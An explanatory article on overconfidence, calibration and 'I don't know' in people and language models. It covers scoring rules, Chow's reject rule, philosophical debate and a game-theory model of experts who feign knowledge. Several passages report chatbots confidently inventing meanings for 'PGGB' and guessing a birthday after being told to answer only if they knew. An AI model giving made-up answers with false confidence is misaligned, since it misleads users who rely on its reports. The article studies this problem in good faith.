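# Training people and AI systems to say "I don't know" as a remedy for overconfident error

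## Overconfidence, calibration and the ways of saying "I don't know"

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Psychologists have measured it in people since at least the 1970s. AI researchers now study a similar fault in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a model confidently states a plausible falsehood, they call it a hallucination. One proposed remedy is to train people and models to express uncertainty, most simply by saying "I don't know".

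A 1977 experiment by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed overconfidence in people. Participants answered questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that each answer was right. Absinthe is a liqueur, but many people confuse it with amethyst and choose the stone. According to Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, participants who said they were 100% sure of an answer tended to be right only 70 to 85% of the time.

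*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking chatbots the simple question of what PGGB stands for. In November 2025, ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, though the Production Guild of Great Britain does have those initials. Kalai and colleagues would expect a reliable human assistant to admit not knowing or to ask where the letters came from, but none of the chatbots did either.

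Confidence matters because it affects whether people check a mistaken belief before acting on it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British behavioural science consultancy, gives the example of a man who vaguely thinks his meeting is at three o'clock. Because he knows he is unsure, he checks his calendar and finds out in time that the meeting is at two. He would not have checked if he had been certain.

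A language model writes by computing a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model therefore learns what a fluent continuation looks like, and a high probability for the next word does not mean that the sentence is probably true. Developers then train the model to give helpful answers, typically through reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026). In this method, the model produces answers, each answer is scored using people's judgements of which answers are better, and an algorithm adjusts the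 model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more probable. Whether the model says "I don't know" more often after this stage depends largely on how the scoring treats that reply.

### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give at 80% confidence. The writer Julia Galef has published a home test of calibration. The reader answers forty questions with two options each, such as whether Germany or France had more people in 2019, and marks a confidence of 55, 65, 75, 85 or 95% beside each answer. (The scale starts near 50% because a blind guess between two options is right half the time.) The reader then works out what share of the answers at each confidence level were right. If six of ten answers marked 55% were right, for example, the result would be 60%, which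 is close to the stated figure.

Calibration can only be measured over a set of answers. One wrong answer given at 80% confidence doesn't show poor calibration, since a perfectly calibrated person gets one in five such answers wrong. The set also has to be large. If forty answers are spread evenly over five confidence levels, each level has only eight, and one lucky guess raises the accuracy at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

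A simpler measure of overconfidence is mean confidence minus mean accuracy. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) uses it to study students who diagnose illnesses from lists of symptoms. Someone who is 70% confident on average and right 55% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The Behavioural Insights Team cites the same average gap from a review of several hundred studies. Because the measure is an average, opposite errors can cancel, so a person who is very overconfident about history and very underconfident about geography may score zero.

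Discrimination, also known as resolution, is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, separate it from calibration with a hypothetical doctor who estimates the sex of unborn children. A doctor who always gives a 50% chance of a boy is perfectly calibrated, since about half of all newborns are boys, but shows no discrimination, because the estimate is the same for boys and girls. Another doctor sometimes says 100% and is often wrong. This doctor is overconfident but shows some discrimination, because boys are much more common among the babies given 100% than among those given 0%. The Brier score, a widely used overall measure, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). It combines calibration and discrimination in one figure, and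 as Stone and Opel point out, two people can earn the same score while one is better at some parts of the task and worse at others.

The Behavioural Insights Team would put effort into calibration before resolution. It compares calibration to good form in weightlifting, which everyone can learn, and high resolution to a heavy load, which is unrealistic for most people. The doctor who always says 50% shows the limit of that advice, because the estimate, however well calibrated, doesn't help anyone who wants to know about one particular child.

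The word "overconfidence" itself covers several different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sort the research literature into three forms:

- Overestimation is too high an opinion of one's own performance. A student believes that he got five questions out of ten right when he got three.
- Overplacement is too high an opinion of one's performance relative to others. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class did better.
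- Overprecision is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Asked for the length of the Nile, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, and across many such questions the ranges contain it less than half the time.

Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but mistakenly believe that they did worse than others; on easy tasks, both errors reverse. Overestimation and overprecision are harder to separate. When someone states their confidence in a particular answer, being too sure that it is right counts as both, and Moore and Healy criticise the field for relying so heavily on this method. However, the ambiguity matters little for deciding whether to answer a question or stay silent, because that decision depends on confidence in the single answer.

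### Ways of expressing uncertainty

The simplest way is abstention, which means declining to answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by leaving the space blank. Abstentions are easy to recognise and count, but the listener learns only that the speaker's confidence fell below the speaker's threshold for answering. Where that threshold should be depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

A hedge such as "I would guess" or "probably" gives the listener an answer with a warning that it may be wrong. This is more informative than silence, but nobody can check the hedge's calibration without first deciding what probability it stands for. Only a stated probability allows a direct test of calibration. A listener can also turn stated probabilities into abstentions by ignoring every answer below, say, 75%, but can't recover a probability from an abstention.

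One can also give a less specific answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 article, contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. Someone who knows the season but not the day can give the second answer with full confidence and be right. Leaving out a doubtful detail works the same way. Asking for context is also sensible when a question contains initials such as PGGB, which may have several meanings.

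The same paper gives an example in which a model used none of these. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Three attempts at one question are only an anecdote, but they show that permission to abstain is not always enough.

Experiments rarely capture the whole range of ways to express uncertainty. Many sort replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues, who use this scheme, concede that it is deliberately simple and leaves out phrases like "I would guess".

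### Answering less often and choosing better what to answer

Training someone to say "I don't know" can change how readily they answer or how well they distinguish what they know from what they don't. Counting wrong answers is not enough to tell which has changed.

Suppose someone answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After training, the same person says "I don't know" to 30 of them. If the person picks those questions at random, the 30 will include on average 18 that would have been right and 12 that would have been wrong, leaving 42 right answers and 28 wrong ones. If instead 25 of the 30 would have been wrong, 55 right answers and 15 wrong ones remain.

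| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Silent | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Silent on 30 at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 70% | 40% |
| Silent on 30, of which 25 would have been wrong | 55 | 15 | 30 | 70% | 21% |

Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, here 70 out of 100 whether the silence is random or well chosen. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, which is 40% (28 out of 70) after random silence and about 21% (15 out of 70) after well-chosen silence. Random silence cuts the number of wrong answers from 40 to 28, and a report that gave only this number would make the training look like a success. But a listener has no more reason to believe an answer than before, and random silence also removes 18 right answers, compared with five for well-chosen silence.

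A fall in selective risk is better evidence that discrimination has improved, but it is not proof. If the person in the last row drops another 20 answers, the ones they feel least sure about, and 8 of those are wrong, they are left with 43 right and 7 wrong. Selective risk falls again, to 14%, while coverage drops to 50%. This happens because the person has applied the same sense of doubt more strictly, not because they have become better at telling what they know from what they don't. A fair comparison therefore uses selective risk at equal coverage or a direct measure of discrimination.

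Better calibration does not necessarily make people better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered either. A course might teach an overconfident person to subtract ten points from every confidence they state. This would reduce their overconfidence, and may eliminate it, but the order of their answers from most to least sure would stay the same. If they dropped their 30 least confident answers out of 100, they would drop the same 30 as before, so the selective risk at 70% coverage would not change. The course can still change how many questions the person chooses to answer, which is useful when errors have serious consequences.

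### The hard-easy effect

Question difficulty also complicates comparisons of calibration, because hard questions produce overconfidence and easy ones produce underconfidence. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. According to the rough ranges Stone and Opel give, people are overconfident on questions they answer correctly 50 to 70% of the time, best calibrated at 70 to 80%, and underconfident at 80 to 100%.

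Moore and Healy produced the effect in an experiment in which 82 participants each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and estimated their own score before seeing the answers. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates. On the easy quizzes, participants scored 8.86 on average and believed they had scored 8.64. On the medium quizzes, they scored 5.92 and believed they had scored 5.93. On the hard quizzes, they scored 0.71 and believed they had scored 1.50, about twice their actual score.

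Their explanation does not require vanity. Before a quiz, a person expects some typical score, *m*. Afterwards the person has a rough feeling, *y*, for how it went. Because the feeling is unreliable, a sensible estimate lies between the two:

estimated score = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *y*

where the weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the feeling becomes less reliable. Take an expected score of 5 and a weight of 0.1. Someone whose true score is 9, and whose feeling is on average correct, will estimate 8.6. Someone whose true score is 1 will estimate 1.4. The same rule yields underestimation on the easy quiz and overestimation on the hard one. A rival account blames the questions: researchers have picked unusually tricky items, and overconfidence goes down when they draw questions at random from a familiar subject. Moore and Healy regard this finding as compatible with their theory,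 since a random draw includes some very easy items and people judge their own performance better on familiar ground. How much of the effect would survive better methods remains in dispute.

Whatever its cause, the effect can make training look better than it was. Stone and Opel describe a 1977 experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to distinguish European from American handwriting by showing them samples of each. The trained participants were better calibrated than the untrained ones, but they also answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 51%. That moved them from the range of accuracy where people are overconfident to the range where they are best calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the participants had learned something about handwriting, which made the questions easier, and had not become better judges of their own certainty. Using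 the same questions before and after training would not remove the problem, because anyone who learns the subject in between finds them easier the second time. A gain in calibration is convincing only if accuracy has stayed roughly the same.

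## When saying "I don't know" is better than answering

Whether to answer or to say "I don't know" depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer does. A test can put numbers on both. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the error penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

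*p* − *L* × (1 − *p*)

while abstaining earns zero. The average is positive when *p* × (1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so one should answer only if *p* exceeds

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

This is the confidence threshold. A penalty of one point puts it at 50%, and a penalty of nine points puts it at 90%.

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" earns zero, then answering and abstaining are worth the same on average at a 75% chance of being right. At a 60% chance, answering earns an average of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. At a 90% chance, answering is better because it earns an average of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points.

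If wrong answers lose no points, the threshold is zero and guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that the best guess scores better than abstaining on average, whatever the test-taker believes. This holds as long as there are finitely many possible answers and one of them is right, because at least one must then have some chance of being right. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average. Many benchmarks for language models don't subtract points for errors, whereas some exams for people do.

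Other scoring schemes create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues prefer to give one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and *t* points for abstaining, because people find this easier to follow. For example, if "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a guess is worth making only at more than 75% confidence. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and zero for abstaining, so an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *t* on average. Under all three schemes, the best choice is to answer only when confidence exceeds *t*.

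The penalty also determines which questions are best left unanswered. The table below gives scores for the earlier example of a person facing 100 questions, including the case where the person withholds 20 more of their least certain answers.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | No penalty | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
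| Silent on 30 at random | 42 | 28 | 42 | 14 | −42 | −210 |
| Silent on 30, well chosen | 55 | 15 | 55 | 40 | 10 | −80 |
| Silent on 50, well chosen | 43 | 7 | 43 | 36 | 22 | −20 |
| Silent on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When errors carry no penalty, answering every question scores highest. With a penalty of one point per error, it is best to withhold 30 answers. With three points it is best to withhold 50, and with nine points it is best to answer nothing. At nine points, the total is above zero only if more than 90% of the answers given are right, and even the most cautious pattern of answering reaches only 86%.

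When each error loses three points, saying "I don't know" at random raises the score from −60 to −42, even though the person has become no better at telling good answers from bad. A higher score under a penalty therefore doesn't prove better discrimination, because anyone who loses points on average by answering can gain by answering less.

### Chow's rule

Engineers met this problem when they built machines to read printed characters. Such a machine estimates how likely each mark is to be an A, a B and so on. C. K. Chow published a solution in 1957 and worked out its consequences in a 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Under his rule, the machine rejects a mark whenever the highest of these probabilities falls below a threshold, and the mark goes to a second scan or a human inspector. No other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer marks. Hellman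 and Raviv note in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970) that the threshold should depend on how bad an error is relative to a rejection.

Chow's results also guarantee that if the probabilities are correct and the machine answers only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, at most 25% of its answers will be wrong. The actual share is usually lower, because most answers have a probability well above the threshold.

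Rejection also removes right answers, and it removes more of them per error avoided as the threshold rises. When the machine rejects cases where it is 75% sure, it loses three right answers for every error it avoids, and at 90% it loses nine. Chow observed that removing the last few errors generally takes excessive rejection.

In one of his examples, a machine sorts items of two equally common kinds, using a measurement whose ranges partly overlap. It can be certain about items outside the overlap, but for the 37.5% that fall inside, its best guess is right only two times in three. If it must classify everything, it gets 12.5% of all items wrong. If it rejects every item in the overlap, it makes no errors, but it loses the 25% of all items that it would have guessed correctly. Rejection is therefore worthwhile only if one error is worse than losing two correct answers.

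### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's guarantee depends on the probabilities being correct. Suppose someone believes an answer is 90% likely to be right when the true chance is 60%. With a penalty of three points, this person answers, expecting to gain 0.6 points, but loses 0.6 on average. Conversely, someone who feels 60% sure but is right 90% of the time will abstain and miss an average gain of 0.6 points.

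A harsher penalty doesn't fix this. If each error loses eight points, the threshold for answering is about 89%, so the overconfident person still answers and now loses 2.6 points on average. At ten points, the threshold passes 90% and the person says "I don't know." But they also say it on every other question where they feel 90% sure, including those where their confidence is justified, because the penalty doesn't help them tell which those are.

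*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reaches a similar conclusion for machines. It shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections if the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. A person who is overconfident about history and underconfident about geography could do the same by demanding more certainty of themselves in history. However, they would first need records of their past answers to discover this pattern.

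In early 2026, Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to four leading language models and stated the scoring with each question. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models finished below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often. The totals don't show whether the models misjudged their chances of being right, or judged them well but answered even when the chances were too low.

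### Proper scoring rules

When a test penalizes wrong answers but allows "I don't know", a response shows only whether the person's confidence is above or below one threshold. To measure the confidence itself, a test can ask for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe.

The Brier score is an example, with the squared gap between report and outcome as the cost of each answer. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. Someone who reports 0.7 pays 0.3², or 0.09, if it is right and 0.7², or 0.49, if it is wrong. The average cost is

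0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Someone who claims certainty and reports 1 pays nothing if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.30. Retreating to 0.5 costs 0.25 either way. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the report is *r*, the average cost is

(*r* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*)

The first part disappears only when the report equals the true chance, so both exaggeration and false modesty cost something.

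Squaring the gap between report and outcome gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true belief. If the penalty were the plain gap, a forecaster who thought an event 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Forecasters would learn to claim certainty about anything they thought more likely than not.

The second part of the formula, *q* × (1 − *q*), remains even when every report is honest and calibrated. Only better discrimination between right and wrong answers can reduce it. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A person who can't tell which ones are right and reports 0.7 for each gets an average penalty of 0.21. Another person can sort them into 50 answers with a 95% chance of being right and 50 with a 45% chance, and reports those figures. The average penalty falls to about 0.15, with the same number of right answers.

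A proper scoring rule has the same limit as the error penalty because it rewards people for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong. Someone who believes an answer is 90% likely to be right when the true chance is 60% will report 0.9 and receive an average Brier penalty of 0.33, compared with 0.24 for reporting 0.6. Over many answers, though, comparing the reports with the results shows where people are overconfident.

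### What a probability conveys and what "I don't know" conveys

A speaker who says "I don't know" doesn't reveal how likely their best answer is to be right, so the listener has to accept the speaker's threshold for answering. An adviser who answers only when at least 75% sure will say "I don't know" when 70% sure. If the listener could easily recover from a mistake and would have acted on a 70% chance, the adviser has withheld useful information.

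The choice between answering and saying "I don't know" matters most when the speaker doesn't know what the answer is for. A reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2006 blog post *I don't know* gives the example of someone who asks how much a box weighs. The reader is 95% confident that it weighs between 10 and 50 pounds, but says "I don't know" because the range seems too wide to be useful. The reader then learns that the person wants to ship the box with a courier whose limit is 70 pounds. The same estimate is now enough to say that the courier will almost certainly accept the box. If the punishment for an overweight box were terrible, 95% confidence would not be enough, and the right reply would be to point to the scales.

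A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Another reader compared the chance of rolling a six with the chance that there was once life on Mars. Even if someone put both at one in six, the two figures would feel different, and "I don't know" would seem natural only for Mars. Yudkowsky replied that the same probability calls for the same betting odds in both cases, but he agreed that a single number hides the amount of evidence and therefore how far new evidence might shift it. More information about a fair die wouldn't change the estimate, but a new rock sample from Mars could change that estimate a great deal. "I don't know" can serve as a crude signal that looking further is worthwhile. Saying "about one in six, but I have very little to go on" conveys both the estimate and how little evidence supports it.

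### Believing truth and avoiding error

The size of the penalty raises an older philosophical question about how bad it is to be wrong. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He described a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks and the owner collects the insurance. Clifford held the owner responsible for the deaths and said he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to be confident on the evidence he had.

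The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896), pointing out that believing truth and avoiding error are separate aims. A person who believed nothing would never be wrong but would also miss every truth. James thought Clifford was too afraid of error, and compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. James still thought it right to wait for evidence in science and in most ordinary matters. He defended belief without proof only where the evidence can't settle an important question and one can't avoid taking a side.

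The error penalty can be read as the number of truths one is willing to give up to avoid one error. Clifford's position corresponds to a very high penalty, and James's to a lower one that varies with the question. The comparison isn't exact, because Clifford objected to how the shipowner formed his belief, whereas a score based on outcomes would not penalize him if the ship arrived safely. Over many voyages, however, an owner who habitually stifles his doubts will be wrong more often than he expects, and the penalties will lower his score.

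James was right that evidence alone can't settle how much risk of error to accept for the chance of a right answer. Evidence bears on how likely an answer is to be true, but the penalty for a wrong answer depends on the harm it would do. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift, and that overstating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study. They add that OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty greater than zero fits that ranking, so the confidence threshold for answering could be 1% or 99%.

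### Is "I don't know" an evasion?

The threshold rule lets a person or system abstain for a score of zero. Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, objects that life rarely offers this option. In his post, an edited transcript of an online chat, an acquaintance asks him how many apples are on a tree that neither of them has seen, and he answers "10 to 1000". He would also bet one dollar to win a million if the tree had fewer than 20, which shows that he gives that possibility a real probability whether he admits it or not. People who say they don't know whether to have their bodies frozen after death for possible revival still either sign up or don't, and most don't. In his view, they have acted on a guess without examining it. Davis, Nesov and PeerInfinity likewise argue in the wiki entry *I Don't Know* that refusing to choose is also a choice.

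The acquaintance argues that people who hear "10 to 1000" may take it for real knowledge, lose money on it and blame the speaker, so it's safer to tell a boss "I don't know". Yudkowsky agrees that this is safer for the speaker, but the boss must still do something and will now plan without whatever the employee knew. He accepts the phrase as shorthand when the listener already knows as much as the speaker, as when two people wonder about a stranger's name. It would not help an alien forced to guess the name, because any English speaker could tell the alien that Michael is a common name and usually a man's.

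The apple tree example partly supports the acquaintance's worry. Readers pointed out that a tree nobody has seen may have no apples, so Yudkowsky's range of "10 to 1000" should have started at zero. He answered that he had been assuming an apple tree in bloom, but a listener who took the range at face value wouldn't have known that.

The rule can account for part of the objection by penalizing silence, as Chow's version does with rejection. If silence loses *c* points, one should answer whenever *p* exceeds (*L* − *c*) / (1 + *L*). With a three-point penalty for errors, a one-point penalty for silence lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. If silence does as much harm as an error, the threshold is zero and even a poor guess is worth giving. In the example of Yudkowsky's boss, silence is harmful. But "I don't know" may do little harm, or even help, if it leads someone to check a calendar or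 call in an expert.

The other part of the objection is Yudkowsky's claim that "I don't know" is "always something to say, not to think", because a clear thinker has probabilities instead. The philosopher Jane Friedman defends a different view in *Suspended Judgment* (2013), which argues that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right and more than the absence of a belief. Before reading this sentence, most people had no belief about whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but they had not suspended judgment about it either, because they had never considered the question.

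Friedman shows that thinking about a question without forming a belief isn't enough to suspend judgment on it. She imagines two people who wonder whether her mother served on the jury in a bank robbery trial in 1970. One sees that he has no evidence and leaves the matter open. The other starts to think, is interrupted by a plumber and forgets the question. Neither has a belief, but only the first has suspended judgment. Deliberately avoiding a belief isn't enough either. Someone so afraid of spiders that he refuses to think about their eyesight isn't agnostic about it. According to Friedman, he and the interrupted man each lack a stance on the question he faces, namely that it is undecided. An agnostic about God, by contrast, has a roughly neutral opinion on whether God exists.

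On Friedman's account, a person can lean towards one answer and still be undecided. This removes much of the conflict with Yudkowsky, since someone may be undecided about whether it will rain, think it 40% likely and take an umbrella. But the account doesn't settle when someone should suspend judgment. Friedman remarked in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) that philosophers had generally said very little about the purpose of doing so. Not everyone accepts that suspending judgment is a separate attitude, either. Some philosophers she cites think it consists of, or at least requires, a belief about one's own state of mind, such as the belief that one doesn't know.

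Her examples do separate an honest "I don't know" from the evasion that Yudkowsky attacks. But the person who weighed the evidence about the jury and the person who shuts out all thoughts of spiders could both say "I don't know," and a listener couldn't tell them apart from the words alone. Asking what odds they would bet at may help, because the person who weighed the evidence can usually give a rough figure.

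## Why experts who care about their reputation avoid admitting ignorance

The scoring schemes above give "I don't know" a fixed score. An adviser who says it to a client has no such guarantee, because the client may conclude that the adviser is incompetent. In Michael Lewis's book *The Undoing Project* (2016), Daryl Morey, later a basketball executive, recalls a job interview at the consultancy McKinsey. The interviewers told him he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. When Morey said this was because he wasn't certain, they replied that clients paid half a million dollars a year, so he had to be sure of what he was saying.

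The economist Matthew Backus and the political scientist Andrew Little quote this story in a 2018 working paper on why experts feign knowledge. In the published article, *I Don't Know* (2020), which shares its title with Yudkowsky's post, they use game theory to work out when an expert would admit ignorance. Their expert wants the same policy as the decision-maker but also wants to look competent, whereas much of the earlier theory concerned experts who wanted a different policy.

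### A regulator and a scientist

In their running example, the head of an environmental agency must decide how strictly to limit emissions of a chemical. She doesn't know whether it is harmful, so she asks a scientist. He is either competent or incompetent, and he knows which. The question is answerable if existing research shows whether the chemical is harmful, and unanswerable otherwise. A competent scientist who reads the research learns the truth if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that nobody can yet tell. An incompetent scientist learns neither.

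An unanswerable question may still have a true answer that comes out later. Nobody can reliably predict the winner of a very close election, but we learn it once the votes are counted. Backus and Little also mention the long-term health effects of vaping, which regulators must address before anyone knows them.

The scientist says that a chemical is "harmful" or "harmless", or says "I don't know", and the regulator then sets a policy between 0 (no limits) and 1 (the strictest limits). The regulator's loss is the squared gap between her policy and the truth (1 if the chemical is harmful, 0 if it is harmless), as in the Brier score, so her best policy equals her probability that the chemical is harmful. She may later learn more, and she revises her probability that the scientist is competent. In the simplest version of the model, the scientist cares only about this last probability.

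### What an honest admission costs

Some invented numbers show the cost. Suppose 60 of 100 scientists are competent and half of all questions are answerable. If everyone is honest, 30 competent scientists give the right answer and 30 say "I don't know", as do all 40 incompetent ones. The regulator therefore hears "I don't know" from 70 scientists, of whom 30 are competent. Her probability that any one of them is competent falls from 60% to 43%. In general, if a share *g* of scientists are competent and a share *a* of questions are answerable, it falls to

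*g* × (1 − *a*) / (*g* × (1 − *a*) + 1 − *g*)

Admitting ignorance hurts a competent scientist's reputation as much as an incompetent one's, even though the competent scientist isn't to blame for not knowing. Explaining that the question has no answer yet doesn't help, because incompetent scientists would give the same explanation if it protected their reputations.

A definite answer, by contrast, would convince the regulator that the scientist was competent, because only competent scientists would give one if everyone were honest. If she can't check the answer, a scientist who doesn't know can raise his reputation from 43% to 100% by making one up, so honesty can't last. Backus and Little go further, concluding that an unchecked scientist who cares only about his reputation would convey nothing useful, because what he knows about the chemical has no bearing on his interests. They acknowledge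 that both the premise and the prediction are extreme.

### Checking whether the prediction came true

An obvious remedy is to wait and see whether the scientist was right. Suppose the chemical has a 60% chance of being harmful, and a scientist who doesn't know says "harmful". If he turns out to be right, he looks competent for certain. If he turns out to be wrong, the regulator learns that he was guessing, but competent scientists facing unanswerable questions have nothing to go on either, and guess no better than incompetent ones. According to Backus and Little, the worst she can reasonably conclude is that he didn't know, which puts him at 43%, where an honest admission would have put him anyway. The guess leaves him with an expected reputation of at least

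0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 43% = 77%

so he guesses.

Guessing is still better for a scientist's reputation than admitting ignorance, even when the regulator expects guesses. With the invented numbers, the paper's formulas imply that every scientist who doesn't know guesses, and that 69% of these guesses are "harmful". A correct "harmful" now raises a scientist's reputation only from 60% to 65%, and a correct "harmless" raises it to 76%, while a wrong answer still lowers it to 43%. On average, a guess leaves his reputation at 56%, compared with 43% if he admits ignorance.

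This argument depends on what the regulator may believe after a wrong answer. If she could threaten to treat every wrong answer as proof of incompetence, some scientists would stop guessing. Backus and Little rule out this threat by using Markov sequential equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The Markov condition adds that people with identical incentives behave identically, and that observers take this into account even when something unexpected happens. If the regulator can check only the prediction, competent and incompetent scientists who don't know the answer have identical incentives, so she can't tell from a wrong guess which kind made it.

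Without the condition, the threat could produce honesty whenever the reputation left by an honest admission was higher than the chance of guessing right. In the example it would still fail, because an admission leaves a reputation of 43% and a guess has a 60% chance of being right. But if 90 of the 100 scientists were competent, an admission would leave a reputation of 82%, and the threat would work. Backus and Little defend the condition by arguing that beliefs could otherwise depend on irrelevant facts, such as what the scientist had for breakfast. Still, an employer who unfairly blames every wrong prediction on incompetence might get more honest advice than one who reasons correctly.

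### Checking whether the question was answerable

A competent scientist is no better than an incompetent one at guessing the answer to an unanswerable question, but he does know that it is unanswerable. The regulator can use this to judge him if she later learns whether the research could have answered the question. If it could not, admitting ignorance does not hurt his reputation, because every honest scientist would have done the same. If it could, the admission exposes him as incompetent. Giving a definite answer to an unanswerable question exposes him too, even if the answer was right, because nobody could have known it.

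The table below shows the regulator's probability that the scientist is competent, with the same invented numbers, when she expects honest advice.

| What she learns later | After "I don't know" | After a definite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 100% |
| Whether the chemical is harmful | 43% | 100% if right, at least 43% if wrong |
| Whether the question was answerable | 60% if unanswerable, 0% if answerable | 100% if answerable, 0% if unanswerable |

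A competent scientist who doesn't know the answer can now safely admit it. He knows the check will show that the question is unanswerable, so admitting ignorance leaves his reputation at 60%, while guessing would leave it at zero.

An incompetent scientist has to gamble because he can't tell whether a question is answerable. When half of all questions are, he can expect 30% from admitting ignorance (half of 60%) and 50% from guessing, so he is tempted to guess. But as more incompetent scientists guess, definite answers become less impressive and admissions more so. The two options balance when half of these scientists guess and half admit ignorance. If only 30% of questions were answerable, an admission would be worth 42% and a guess 30%, so everyone would be honest.

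Complete honesty requires the share of answerable questions, *a*, to be at most *g* / (1 + *g*), which is 37.5% in the example. A larger share of competent scientists raises this limit, because admitting ignorance then looks less suspicious, but the limit never exceeds 50%. When most questions are answerable, some incompetent experts will still guess.

The regulator's average squared error is 0.24 with no adviser and would fall to 0.168 with a completely honest one. When she checks only the prediction, guessing keeps the error at 0.217, so she gets about a third of the benefit of complete honesty. Checking answerability lowers the error to 0.197. When the adviser says "harmful", she can be 84% sure that this is true under the answerability check, compared with 71% under the prediction check.

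If more than 62.5% of questions are answerable, all the incompetent scientists guess, so anyone who says "I don't know" must be competent. More answerable questions can also lead to worse decisions. Raising the answerable share from 37.5% to 50% increases the regulator's average error from 0.186 to 0.197, because the harm from extra guessing outweighs the benefit of competent scientists knowing more.

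### Experts who also care about the decision

Most experts presumably care at least a little whether their advice leads to a good decision. Backus and Little add this to the model by giving decision quality some weight relative to reputation, with both measured from 0 to 1. In the example, if the regulator believes a scientist who says "harmful" without knowing, her decision has an expected squared error of 0.40. If he admits he doesn't know, the expected error falls to 0.24.

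Without a check, however, admitting ignorance leaves his reputation 0.57 lower (43% instead of 100%). He will be honest only if he cares about the decision at least 3.6 times as much as about his reputation, since 0.57 / 0.16 is about 3.6. Checking the prediction lowers this minimum weight to 2.1. Checking whether the question can be answered lowers it to 1.25, and if 30% of questions are answerable it falls below zero, so he would be honest even if he didn't care about the decision. Backus and Little think experts usually put little weight on the decision, because most policies affect an expert's own life much less than their career does.

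If the only check is whether the question was answerable, a scientist who knows the truth will have the same reputation whether he says "harmful" or "harmless". If he also doesn't care about the decision, he has no reason to report what he knows. He has a reason to do so if he cares even slightly about the decision, or if his prediction is checked too.

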